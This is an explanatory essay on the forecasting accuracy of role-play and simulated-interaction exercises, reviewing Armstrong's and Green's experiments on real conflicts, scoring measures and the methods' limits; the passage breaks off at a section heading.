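# Role-play scenario exercises as a forecasting method: the evidence on accuracy

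## How a role-play exercise works and how its forecasts are scored

In a role-play exercise, people act as the parties to a scenario, such as governments, companies or agencies, and make those parties' decisions. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the modern form began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for playing out battlefield manoeuvres and the chief of the general staff introduced their game to the army. Other armed forces copied it. Health ministries, emergency services, businesses and aid organisations now run exercises too, mostly to train staff or find faults in a plan.

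Some people also use role-play exercises to forecast. The forecasting researcher Armstrong (2001) explained why in *Role Playing*. A conflict unfolds as a series of actions and reactions (A makes an offer, B answers, A answers back), and one person thinking alone has trouble working out how it ends. People who play the parts produce the series themselves. Few people had checked whether what they produce resembles what later happens. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, listed methods of validation among the research still to do. When Armstrong searched the literature a quarter of a century later, he found that lawyers and psychologists used role playing widely but had hardly tested its predictions.

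### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how the neighbouring government would react if an unknown respiratory disease broke out in a port near their shared border. The organisers first narrow this to a question with a checkable answer: within two weeks of the first case, would the neighbour leave the border open, screen travellers, or close it? Armstrong recommends listing the possible decisions like this where they are obvious, and leaving the choice open where they are not, so that nobody overlooks one. The British Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub's *Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* likewise bases the design of the game on the data the analysts need.

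The designers then write the scenario, which WHO (2017), the World Health Organization's manual on simulation exercises, defines as the pre-planned storyline that drives an exercise. In the border example, it contains the disease's death rate, the date of the first case and the state of the port's hospitals. These are scripted inputs, meaning anything the designers fixed before play. Armstrong wants the description to fit on about a page, because players cannot retain much more. He also suggests that colleagues independently write a second version for other groups, because emotionally charged words can push players towards one decision and comparing the groups would show this.

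The organisers then assign the roles. Two people play the neighbour's prime minister and health minister, and two others play envoys from the stricken country. Two people per party is the usual number in the research Armstrong reviewed. Military organisers sort players into "cells" by colour, blue for friendly forces and red for the opponent.

The order of the briefing matters. Armstrong tells organisers to hand out the roles before the description of the situation, and cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues on a law case, in which the 47 pairs who read their roles first reached different outcomes from the 47 pairs who read them afterwards. Organisers may also limit what players can make up. WHO's *Exercise Handbook for participants and exercise management team template* tells participants that the organisers will supply all the data, and that they must not invent figures or further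 scenarios.

The players on each side confer in private and then meet the other side. The envoys offer to share patient data if the border stays open, and the ministers demand that the port also screen departing passengers. If the crisis would take weeks, the organisers skip ahead with a time-jump. At a planned moment, a facilitator hands the ministers a news report of the first death on their side of the border. This report is an inject, which is news or an event that the organisers introduce during play. Organisers usually keep a timetable of when each inject arrives and who delivers it.

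If the envoys agree to the screening, somebody must decide how many infected travellers it catches. This step is called adjudication, and the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook distinguishes four ways of doing it. Umpires can rule from their own professional judgement (free adjudication), apply fixed rules and data (rigid), or apply the rules but keep the power to overrule them (semi-rigid). Players and umpires can also settle the result by consensus. A free umpire has a great deal of influence because, according to CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, the referees are in essence creating the next situation. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that an umpire can turn into a "dominant player". For example, if the umpire in the border exercise rules that screening misses half the cases, and the ministers then close the border, the umpire is partly responsible for the closure.

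The offer, the counter-demand and the closure are played outputs because the players' own decisions produced them. The umpire's ruling doesn't fit neatly into either category, since no designer fixed it beforehand and no player chose it.

The exercise ends with a debriefing. Armstrong has all players write down the final decision independently, because the two sides sometimes leave with different ideas of what they agreed. If they ran out of time, they write what they think the decision would have been. Training exercises focus instead on a group discussion called a hot wash. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2020) has facilitators use this discussion to ask whether the exercise met its objectives, what went well, and which major gaps need attention.

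These steps make up one run. For a forecast, Armstrong would hold about ten runs, each with new players, using one description in five of them and the other description in the rest. He would hold more if the answers varied widely.

### Who decides what happens next

Organisers use format names loosely, so the practical way to tell the formats apart is by who decides what happens next.

In a tabletop exercise, the organisers mostly decide how events unfold. Officials or experts discuss a prepared scenario that advances through scripted developments called injects. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise Manual* grew out of one such exercise, held for the G20 health ministers in Berlin in May 2017. In the strictest version of the format, the next inject arrives whatever the participants have just agreed, so their discussion does not affect the course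 of the crisis.

In a war game, opposing teams' moves affect what happens next, usually through an umpire or a set of rules. The NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires players who make decisions, some friction that makes deciding hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. But war games are not sharply distinct from tabletop exercises. NATO accepts scripted injects as a source of friction in place of a live opponent, and under the US government's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the consequences of players' actions in a game may be either pre-scripted or decided during play. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "war game" alone whether the players had any influence over events.

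In a negotiation simulation, each party has its own goals, and what happens next depends on what the parties agree or fail to agree, so no umpire is needed to determine whether there is a deal. Simulated interaction, the forecasting method of Kesten Green and Armstrong, works in much the same way but has a narrower purpose. Groups act out a described conflict, and the decision they reach is the forecast. One of the real disputes used in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) was a 1975 quarrel between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Green disguised the names, and the players had to settle whether the downstream country would declare war, bomb the upstream country's dam, or receive more water.

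### What an exercise can yield

A forecaster might get any of four results from these formats: a predicted decision, a predicted course of events, a list of weak points, or a change in the participants' own forecasts. These results differ a lot in how well they can be scored.

A predicted decision is the easiest. "The neighbour closes the border" is right or wrong once the two weeks are up.

A predicted course of events (closure, then shortages, then protests, then reopening) is harder to score, because someone must first break it into separate claims with dates. It is also much less likely to come true than it seems. If each of the four steps has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. A single run produces one detailed story of this kind, and the detail makes it persuasive. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that a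 war game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, and that a single run can teach false lessons.

Most organisers want a list of weak points. "The port has no reserve of masks" is a useful finding, but it describes the present, and an inspector could confirm it by looking in the warehouse. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to state what will fail and under what conditions. A list of predicted failures is still hard to score without a list of what will hold up, because scorers can't count the failures that nobody predicted.

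Participants' own forecasts can be scored if the organisers collect them as probabilities before and after play. Few of the manuals' standard outputs take that form. The US doctrine lists "changes in perceptions" as one purpose of a tabletop exercise but does not address whether the new perceptions are more accurate than the old. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, held that a good game increases understanding and that gaming is not a solution method. That may well be so, but people who understand a crisis better should also give probabilities that are at least somewhat more accurate.

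The British and NATO handbooks both state that war games are not predictive, although the British handbook also cites Green's experiments as some evidence that role play predicts decisions well.

### The scoring measures

The hit rate is the share of forecasts that matched the actual outcome. If ten groups play the border exercise, six close the border, and the real government later does the same, the hit rate is 60%. That is well above the 33% expected from picking at random among three options, but close to the 50% expected with two. The eight conflicts in Green's study had different numbers of options, so the hit rate expected by chance ranged from 17% to 33% and averaged 28%.

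The score also depends on what counts as one forecast. The two sides' written reports from a single run are not two independent forecasts, since they describe the same meeting. The exercise can fairly be scored as six correct forecasts out of ten, counting each group separately, or as one correct forecast out of one, counting only the majority verdict of the ten groups.

Error reduction compares two methods. It is the share of the old method's errors that the new one removes:

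error reduction = (new hit rate − old hit rate) ÷ (100 − old hit rate)

Forecasters call predictions made without a formal method unaided judgement. If people who only read about the border dispute and chose the most likely outcome this way were right 40% of the time, the role players' 60% would mean that role play removed (60 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or 33%, of the errors. Averages of this measure can mislead. If a method raises the hit rate from 0% to 50% in one conflict and from 80% to 100% in another, the error reductions are 50% and 100%, with a mean of 75%. The error reduction calculated from the average hit rates (40% and 75%) is only 58%. Green's published figures are means over conflicts.

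Probability forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. For example, a participant might put the chance of a border closure at 30% before the exercise and 60% after it. Her score improves from 0.49 (0.7 squared) to 0.16 (0.4 squared) if the border closes, but worsens from 0.09 to 0.36 if it stays open. Reporting only that the exercise raised her estimate therefore does not show that it made her forecast more accurate.

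Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of twenty events and fourteen of them happen, those forecasts are well calibrated. If only nine happen, she was overconfident. Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. In a region where one country in ten closes its border, someone who gives every country a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which countries are more likely to close theirs. Calibration also takes many forecasts to measure, so no one can judge it from a single exercise.

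### Why a match found afterwards is weak evidence

Most claims that an exercise foresaw something use none of these measures. Somebody looks back after the event and finds a resemblance.

Vague claims fit almost any outcome. "Coordination between agencies will come under strain" would fit a mild epidemic, a severe one, and probably a flood. With specific claims, the person looking back picks which ones to check. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month war game of a German war with France. The UK Ministry of Defence credits him with anticipating Germany's Schlieffen plan and Britain's commitment to Belgium. But in the same game France fell before the British could intervene, partly because shipping the army across the Channel took 34 days instead of the seven the Admiralty had envisaged. Britain reworked its plans, and in 1914 its troops arrived in time. So the game's main outcome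 did not come true, quite possibly because people acted on it. That made the game worth running but nearly useless as a test of forecasting. The ministry also does not record whether the German players chose their plan or Grierson's staff wrote it for them.

People also remember the successes. Admiral Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that nothing in the war with Japan had been a surprise except the kamikaze attacks, because players had re-enacted it there "in so many different ways". The speech is now routinely cited to promote war games. But if players try enough variations, one will match whatever happens, and Nimitz didn't say how many runs matched nothing. Careful researchers face a milder form of this selection. Armstrong points out that those who test methods on past conflicts may be drawn to the surprising ones, where expert opinion does badly and any rival method looks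 good.

On 18 October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners held a pandemic exercise called Event 201 in New York. In *Tabletop Exercises*, the Center describes its training exercises as based on fictional scenarios and inputs. The designers of such an exercise choose the pandemic, so it is not a prediction by the players. The players' decisions also depend on the script. If players acting as ministers close a border against a disease that kills one patient in ten, their decision is a forecast about a disease of that kind, and a much milder outbreak does not test it.

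Judging a claimed success requires knowing whether anyone recorded the forecast beforehand, whether the players chose the outcome or followed a script, and what a simple alternative would have predicted. From 1908, Washington and Lee University staged mock conventions to pick the presidential candidate of the party out of office, usually two or three months before the real convention. Through 1984, the mock delegates named 13 of 18 candidates correctly. They made their own choices before the event, so the record meets the first two tests. Armstrong then compared their choices with opinion polls, which had been available since 1936. Over that period, the mock conventions were no more accurate than the polls, as each picked the nominee eight times out of twelve.

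## Experiments: acted-out conflicts compared with expert judgement

Between the 1970s and 2005, Armstrong and then Green compared role play with other ways of forecasting real conflicts. They gave the same written description to groups that acted the conflict out and to people who forecast by unaided judgement. Green also recruited specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In his final tally of eight conflicts, the role-play groups were right 62% of the time, while the game theorists and students using unaided judgement were each right 31% of the time.

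### The Nurses Dispute, step by step

One of the eight conflicts was a nurses' strike over pay. The nurses were angry because management had offered them a much smaller rise than it had already given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors. A government agency had appointed a mediator. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) asked participants what management and the union would agree to.

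The chief negotiators on both sides cooperated with him. After the two sides settled, members of the nurses' team used his materials to act out the dispute, and the chief negotiator could not suggest any improvements to the description.

In most of these experiments the researchers changed the names of people and organisations so that players could not rely on remembering what had happened. Green used the real names in the Nurses Dispute at first, but replaced them after one volunteer withdrew, unhappy at having to play a real person.

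Each group had five players: two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. Green asked most of the players which side they would identify with in a pay dispute and cast them accordingly, giving the mediator's part to the undecided. He handed every player one role sheet and told them to stay in that role until the end. The players then read the description of the strike, put on name badges and introduced themselves in character.

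The two sides then arranged a meeting. They could talk privately, call further meetings and improvise, as long as they stayed in character and kept to the facts in the description. The mediators from all the groups waited together elsewhere. If a group had not settled within 30 minutes, it had to accept its mediator. Green added this rule to imitate a new employment law.

From the start, the players had a questionnaire with a fixed list of possible decisions, and they knew they would have to match their result to one of them. Most groups took 45 minutes to an hour, and then each player recorded the result.

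Of the 22 groups, 18 (82%) chose the option that matched the real settlement, which was a compromise. A random pick would have been right 33% of the time. Two of the 18 groups, made up of people with relevant experience such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, were still arguing when Green stopped them after an hour and a half. They then wrote down what they thought would have happened, so their answers were predictions rather than outcomes of the role-play. Leaving them out barely changes the hit rate (16 of 20, or 80%).

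People who only read about the strike also did fairly well. Green gave 22 people the description and all the role sheets, with up to an hour to decide alone, and 15 (68%) picked the right option. Seven of 14 game theorists (50%) picked it. For this dispute, acting was only 14 percentage points more accurate than the 22 readers.

### Armstrong's results and the Panalba case

Armstrong had earlier reported a much wider gap. Across five real conflicts, role players were right in 56% of 143 forecasts. People who gave an opinion without acting were right in 16% of 172, worse than the 25% expected from random picks. In his usual design, two pairs of adversaries prepared for 20 minutes and then met at a conference table.

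The largest difference came from a 1961 plan by the appliance maker Philco to sell its goods through a supermarket chain, with a discount for shoppers based on their grocery receipts. The supermarket accepted the plan, as it did in 75% of the role plays, but only 3% of the people giving opinions expected it to.

Armstrong called these opinions "expert", but in most of the experiments the same participants acted out one conflict and judged another "as experts". The 16% figure therefore doesn't measure how well specialists forecast.

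Green compared role play with forecasts by game theorists. He e-mailed 558 addresses, most of them belonging to members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 game theorists sent back at least one forecast. He reused Armstrong's descriptions and role-play data for four conflicts and added two more, including the Nurses Dispute. Across the six conflicts, role play was right 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement.

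Game theorists were more accurate than role-players in one of the six conflicts, by 84% to 76%. That conflict was over Panalba, an Upjohn Corporation drug that the US Food and Drug Administration wanted off the market. Groups of seven acted as Upjohn's board and had 45 minutes to choose among five responses, which ranged from recalling the drug at once to selling it while fighting the ban in every way available. None of the 83 groups withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to sell and fight, as Upjohn did. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they themselves would do, only 2% chose that option, so the roles clearly changed people's behaviour.

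In the Panalba role play, nobody played the regulators or the patients, so the board had no opponent to react to. Armstrong (2002) excluded Panalba from the comparison in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* for this reason. Without it, role play scored 61% and the game theorists scored 28%, the same as chance. Armstrong suggested calling role plays in which the parties meet "simulated interactions". Green adopted the name in his 2005 paper and also excluded Panalba.

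There is a decent defence for dropping Panalba, although dropping a case after seeing that it favours the other side is normally a bad sign. Armstrong's 2001 chapter, written when he knew of no direct comparison between role play and game theory, had already listed Panalba separately as a case without interaction. It had also argued that role play helps most when two parties respond to each other.

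In 2002 Green reported that game theorists forecast significantly better than people using unaided judgement (37% against 28%). Excluding the Panalba conflict removes almost all of that difference, and the figures become 28% and 27%.

### Eight conflicts

For the 2005 paper, Green added three conflicts to the remaining five. Water Dispute was the quarrel between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates. In Telco Takeover, the American telephone company Alltel tried in 2001 to buy its smaller rival CenturyTel, whose board was reluctant to sell. In Personal Grievance, a long-serving employee of a New Zealand students' association disputed her pay grade.

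The older five were the Nurses Dispute; Distribution Channel (the Philco plan); the 55% Pay Plan (American football players demanded 55% of the clubs' gross revenue); Zenith Investment (British Steel had to decide whether to buy one new plant, two or none); and Artists Protest (Dutch artists occupied a museum to demand government support). In the table, the number of forecasts is in brackets after each hit rate.

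| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction | Error reduction, simulated interaction against game theorists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | 17% | 5% (60) | 6% (17) | 29% (14) | 24% |
| 55% Pay Plan | 25% | 13% (38) | 29% (17) | 60% (10) | 44% |
| Distribution Channel | 33% | 15% (68) | 23% (13) | 75% (12) | 68% |
| Telco Takeover | 25% | 29% (34) | 0% (7) | 40% (10) | 40% |
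| Zenith Investment | 33% | 35% (43) | 22% (18) | 59% (17) | 47% |
| Personal Grievance | 25% | 35% (31) | 43% (7) | 60% (10) | 30% |
| Water Dispute | 33% | 51% (35) | 75% (8) | 90% (10) | 60% |
| Nurses Dispute | 33% | 64% (45) | 50% (14) | 82% (22) | 64% |
| Average | 28% | 31% (354) | 31% (101) | 62% (105) | 47% |

Green published the error reductions for Artists Protest and Distribution Channel and the average for all eight conflicts. The others follow from his hit rates. In the Nurses Dispute, for instance, the game theorists were wrong 50% of the time and the role players 18%, so role play reduced error by 32 percentage points, or 64%. In Telco Takeover, the game theorists were always wrong and the role players were wrong 60% of the time, a 40% reduction in error.

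The 47% figure is the average of the eight reductions in error. Calculating the reduction from the average hit rates (62% and 31%) instead gives 45%. Green also describes the gain over unaided judgement as a halving of error, which slightly overstates it, since the average error fell from 69% to 38%.

Simulated interaction was the most accurate method in every row, but some rows depend on very few forecasts. In the Water Dispute, nine of ten role-play groups were right, compared with six of eight game theorists. One more wrong group would have cut the lead to 80% against 75%. With ten runs, a hit rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The average over eight conflicts is much more reliable than any single row.

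### Combining the runs

A forecaster who role-plays the same conflict several times can combine the results instead of relying on one run. Green did this by taking the most common outcome in each conflict as the forecast. The combined role-play forecast was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common choice was right in three.

Combining runs helps when they are wrong in different ways. In Telco Takeover, only four of ten groups reached the real outcome, but the other six were spread over three wrong options, so the right one still came first. It would have lost its lead if a single group had switched to the most popular wrong option.

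The one failure was Artists Protest, where the Dutch government gave in to the artists but only four of the 14 groups (29%) ended that way. Forecasters had six options, more than in any other conflict, so a random pick would have been right 17% of the time. According to Green, 13 of the 14 groups chose either the real decision or a similar one. A minister who relied on the most common outcome would have expected substantial concessions, though not a complete surrender. That forecast would have been wrong, but considerably more useful than one would expect from the 29%.

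Green later tried to give credit for such near misses by asking five people to read what had happened in each conflict and rate every option from 0 to 10 for its usefulness as a forecast. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6, the game theorists 4.3 and random picks 4.1. The raters agreed with one another only modestly. For three conflicts, most thought that no option fully matched the real outcome. One of the three was the Nurses Dispute, where a rater called the option Green had counted as correct "wishy-washy". The methods rank in the same order without the strict definition of a hit, but the exact percentages depend on that definition.

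Armstrong had also studied a conflict that is not among the eight, and it weakens the record of combined forecasts. The editors of a new academic journal were negotiating a contract with their publisher. Armstrong was one of the negotiators and was confident of a deal, but the talks failed, which hurt both sides. Role players failed to agree 42% of the time, while only 12% of the people giving opinions expected a failure. The role plays would have been a valuable warning, but most of them ended in a deal, so anyone who treated the majority outcome as the forecast would have been wrong.

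Role-playing a conflict many times need not take much time. Green estimated that ten role-play forecasts would take the equivalent of 50 hours of expert time, about the same as ten forecasts by game theorists. He allowed 40 of those hours for writing the description of the conflict, which every method needs.

### Experts who reason from similar cases

Game theorists are experts on strategy in general, but few have direct experience of conflicts such as hospital pay disputes. People with that kind of experience would provide a fairer test of expert judgement. For his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) recruited such experts and asked some of them to use structured analogies. In this method, the expert lists past conflicts that resemble the current one, and an administrator turns the list into a forecast. In the Nurses Dispute, for example, a mediator might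 recall two earlier hospital strikes, say how closely each resembled this one, and match each outcome to one of the given options.

Experts relying on unaided judgement were right about a third of the time, no better than the game theorists. Experts using structured analogies, a method that asks them to recall specific cases, were right in 45% of 60 forecasts. Simulated interaction with student players was right 62% of the time. Structured analogies therefore closed somewhat less than half of the gap between unaided judgement and simulated interaction.

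*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reported nearly the same averages (46% with analogies and 32% without), but accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Their forecasts were about as accurate as those from simulated interaction, which requires assembling players.

This result doesn't establish that the two methods are equally accurate, because the experts who could recall two good analogies may have been working mostly on more ordinary conflicts, which are easier to forecast. Still, it suggests that role play is most useful for unprecedented conflicts, where nobody has experience of similar disputes. If someone has lived through several similar disputes, asking that person about them in a structured way may work about as well as role play.

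### The 2002 exchange

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published Green's 2002 paper with commentaries by Armstrong, Erev and colleagues, Goodwin, Bolton, Shefrin and Wright. Much of the disagreement was about whether Green had tested game theory fairly.

Goodwin suggested, as did Erev and colleagues, that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. In the 2005 paper, Green addressed this by looking at five earlier studies that applied game theory to real conflicts. He worked out that the researchers had favoured four types: civil unrest, responses to a new competitor, disputes over a shared resource, and rivalries among a few parties who know each other well and deal with each other repeatedly. He showed that all eight of his own conflicts fitted at least one of these types.

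The game theorists did better on the three new conflicts than on the earlier five, averaging 39% accuracy compared with 26%. But their results ranged from 0% in Telco Takeover to 75% in the Water Dispute, and simulated interaction was more accurate in all three, averaging 63%. This answers the objection reasonably well but not completely. Green acknowledged that some game theorists would reject his list of suitable conflicts, and three new cases can't rule out that a better-chosen type of conflict would favour them.

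*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post that summarises Wright's commentary, also reports that Bolton objected to how Green had tested game theory. Bolton argued that role playing itself depends on game theory, because designers need it to set up the role play.

The objection to the test is strong. A game theorist who works formally would write down the players, their options and how much each player values every outcome, then calculate what they will do. There is no sign that Green's game theorists did this. They spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict, including reading time. Green asked them how they had reached each forecast, and five economics students rated the answers from 0 to 10. The answers averaged 2.6 for evidence of game-theoretic knowledge and 2.2 for applying it. Forecasts that scored at least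 3 for knowledge were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

Green's defence was that he had defined game theory as what game theorists do when given a practical forecasting problem. If formal models would have helped, these volunteers had good reason to build them, because they knew he would publish their names. That definition is sensible for advising a manager who is deciding whom to hire. But it doesn't show how well a formal model would have done, and Green conceded in 2005 that one could plausibly say nobody had yet formally tested game theory. His results are better understood as comparing role play with the quick opinions of game theorists.

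Bolton's claim about design seems weaker. Armstrong and Green compiled their descriptions from newspaper reports, a television documentary and interviews. A game theorist would also begin by listing the parties and their options, but a journalist or a mediator could make the same list.

Wright was more interested in why the role players did so well. He pointed out that both the students and the game theorists had experience of everyday conflicts and how they end. According to the blog post, he hypothesised that people see the relevance of this experience only once they are absorbed in a role play, because the conflict looks unfamiliar on paper. He proposed stopping some role plays shortly before the end and asking the players to predict the real outcome. If he is right, they should forecast well without finishing the role play.

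The two groups that did not finish in the Nurses Dispute accidentally tested this idea, and both predicted correctly. This is hardly any evidence, because two people who had only read the description would both have been right almost half the time.

Green (2002) maintained in his formal reply, *Embroiled in a conflict*, that none of the commentators' concerns threatened his conclusion. He argued that game theory's forecasting accuracy was a legitimate subject for research, and that its other uses might be ill founded if it could not forecast. He also invited advocates of game theory to repeat the study.

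### How much weight eight conflicts can bear

Green collected 206 forecasts from role players and game theorists, but forecasts of the same conflict are not independent. All the groups that played the Nurses Dispute, for example, used much the same description, so any oddity in it affected all of them. It is therefore safer to count the eight conflicts than the 206 forecasts. Role play was more accurate in all eight. If neither method were better, it would have an even chance of being more accurate in each conflict, and the chance of this happening in all eight would be (½)⁸, or 1 in 256, which is the P value of 0.004 that Green reported. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result in these conflicts.

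Green and Armstrong did not draw the eight conflicts at random, so the conflicts may not be typical. Green used disputes he could readily get information about, and he recognised that this might have biased the selection against game theory. Erev, Roth and colleagues later pointed out that a single well-chosen example can prove that a theory sometimes fails, but is a poor way to measure how well the theory predicts in general.

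Both men checked for such a bias by testing whether role play helped more on the hard conflicts, and found that it didn't. In the 2005 data, it removed 49% of the game theorists' errors on the four conflicts they found easiest and 45% on the four they found hardest. This is mildly reassuring, but the check only compares conflicts within the sample, and across all eight, people who read the description did barely better than chance (31% against 28%). Role play would have much less error to remove in routine disputes, where an informed reader usually knows what will happen. Armstrong recommended the method for large changes and expected experts to cope well with small ones.

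Hindsight could well have inflated the hit rates of every method. Green notes that, except for the 55% Pay Plan and the Nurses Dispute, the researchers wrote the lists of options after the conflicts had ended. They therefore knew which outcome to include, whereas somebody forecasting a live conflict might leave out the one that happens. Whoever writes the description may also unintentionally dwell on the facts that turned out to matter. Forecasters using every method worked from the same descriptions and lists, so hindsight does not easily explain why the role players beat the others, but the 62% is probably too high for ongoing conflicts.

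The 55% Pay Plan comes closest to a real forecast. Armstrong based the description on reports from 1 February 1982, before the football players and club owners had begun to negotiate. On 8 July, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published his prediction that the players would strike, which they later did.

Armstrong and Green describe the scoring differently. Armstrong writes that there were three options and that 60% of the role plays led to a strike. Green lists four options (a long, medium, short or no strike) and counts only the long one as correct, yet he gives the same 60% for role play. If Armstrong's figure includes strikes of any length, the comparison is unfair to the game theorists. Green reported that 88% of them predicted some kind of strike, but he credited only the 29% who chose a long one.

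The finding that acting out a conflict helps would survive if these decisions were reversed, but the P value would no longer be very small. Suppose that the game theorists really won the 55% Pay Plan, by 88% to 60%, and that Panalba goes back into the set. Role play then has the higher average hit rate, by 63% to 43%, and wins seven conflicts out of nine. A record at least that good would arise by luck about 9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for eight out of eight.

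The remaining worry is that so few people produced the evidence. Armstrong ran the early experiments, supplied the role-play results for three of the eight conflicts and wrote a favourable commentary on Green's paper. He expected reviewers to reject Green's paper because it challenged existing beliefs, so, with the journal editor's permission, he told Green that it would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns the reviewers raised.

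The researchers who ran the role plays expected them to do well, and in most cases they knew the right answer. This doesn't suggest that the data are wrong, but sessions run by a sceptic would be a better safeguard than further results from the same researchers. Green published his procedures in detail and put the conflict descriptions online, so others could repeat the work. In 2005, he wrote that he could find no research besides his own and Armstrong's that compared the accuracy of reasonable alternative methods for forecasting decisions in conflicts. Armstrong had asked game theorists to suggest real conflicts for a further test, and none had replied.

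## Who plays: novices, experts and language models

The groups that acted out Green's conflicts were right about twice as often as the people who only read about them, but they differed from the readers in several ways. Each player took a single side, discussed the problem with others and, in most of the conflicts, faced people who wanted something else. Any of these differences could explain the result. If the benefit comes from picturing the other side's position, one thoughtful person can do that alone, but if it comes from knowledge, organisers should recruit experts.

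### Imagining the other side

In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes in a dispute. They asked people to forecast the decisions in nine real conflicts by thinking about how each party would view the situation, without acting anything out. The 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, got 31% of 101 forecasts right. The 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour got 33% of 107 right. Guessing would have got 28% right, and people using no method had got 31% right on Green's eight conflicts. When groups of novices acted out the same nine conflicts, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones.

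Other research on taking someone's perspective is no more encouraging. *A matter of perspective*, an article from the accountancy body ACCA, describes 25 experiments in which Epley and colleagues asked 2,816 Americans and Israelis to predict other people's thoughts, feelings and preferences. Trying to take the other person's perspective never improved accuracy and seemed to reduce it. The explanation given was that reasoning carefully from a mistaken belief about the other side makes the mistake worse. This applies quite well to predicting how a strike ends, although that is a different task from predicting a stranger's preferences. For example, someone who assumes that a government will never give in to protesters can easily think of good reasons why it wouldn't.

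The role players also had role sheets, which some readers lacked. But Green cites a 1989 experiment by Armstrong and Hutcherson in which giving readers the role descriptions made no difference to their accuracy. Discussing the conflict doesn't seem to be enough either. In some of Armstrong's experiments readers discussed it in pairs before choosing, and readers as a whole still did no better than chance, although Green reported no separate figures for the pairs.

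The remaining possible causes include being committed to one role and having to deal with an opponent. Green and Armstrong favour the second, as did the economist Thomas Schelling. He argued in 1961 that straightforward analysis could not map the complexities latent in a conflict, but that a role play generates them. This is plausible, but the role-thinking study can't separate the two causes, because the people who only thought about the conflict had neither a single role nor an opponent. They also worked alone, whereas each role-play forecast came from a group.

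The Panalba case suggests that an opponent isn't always necessary. Nobody played the regulator or the patients, yet the boards' hit rate was 76%, against 34% for the readers. The board members did argue with one another, so there was still some interaction. Armstrong also invented details to emphasize how extreme the case was, which makes it a poor guide to ordinary disputes.

A cleaner experiment would give everyone a role and let teammates confer, but allow only half of the groups to meet the other side. Until someone runs it, the safe conclusion is that imagining the parties is a poor substitute for having people act as them, but it is uncertain how much of the benefit comes from the exchange between opponents.

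### What expertise adds

In a 1987 survey that Green cites, 85% of the 59 forecasting practitioners said their organisations used the opinions of experts in the field to forecast competitors' actions, while only 7% said their organisations used role playing.

*The Ombudsman* (2007), by Green and Armstrong, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices about eight real conflicts. Experts who relied on unaided judgement were little more accurate than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Long experience didn't help, but the experts were still confident in their forecasts.

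Green had found something similar among his game theorists. Those with more than ten years' experience were right in 33% of their forecasts, compared with 39% for those with fewer than five. Forecasts that took over 40 minutes were right 40% of the time, compared with 36% for those that took 25 minutes or less. These differences are too small to mean much. But clients usually have to choose a forecaster by experience, effort and confidence, and none of these was a useful guide here. Expertise helped only when experts used it to recall specific similar disputes, as in the structured analogies experiments.

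An expert might still make a better player than a student. Armstrong advises organisers to choose players somewhat similar to the people they represent, which sounds sensible, since a union negotiator presumably knows how union negotiators behave. But most role players in these experiments were university students recruited because they were available.

Green's 2002 paper contains two small tests of how roles are assigned. In one, groups of ten students played a company's policy committee in Zenith Investment, a scenario based on the British Steel decision. For eight of the 17 groups, Green asked "natural leaders" and "quantitative analysis experts" to identify themselves. He made the leaders chairmen and the quantitative experts finance directors or chief planners, and assigned the other seven roles at random. Five of these eight groups reached the real decision, compared with five of the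 nine groups whose roles were all assigned at random.

Careful casting produced an accuracy of 63% instead of 56%, which is no evidence of a benefit and isn't good evidence against one. Even if all eight specially cast groups had been right, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Casting also wasn't the only difference between the groups. Green paid the specially cast students and gave them up to an hour, while five of the other groups had little more than half an hour for the role play and the questionnaire together.

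The other test was the Nurses Dispute. The two groups of experienced people ran out of time but then predicted the real settlement. Most of the groups without such experience also reached that settlement. The experienced groups may have played more realistically, since real strikes also drag on. Experience might have mattered more if Green had asked how long the strike would last instead of how it would end.

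There is therefore little reason to wait for expert players when forecasting which of a few decisions the parties will reach. This is less certain for technical conflicts. A one-page description is enough for a student to understand a pay claim, but probably not to work out what a navy would do after losing contact with a submarine.

### How roles change the players

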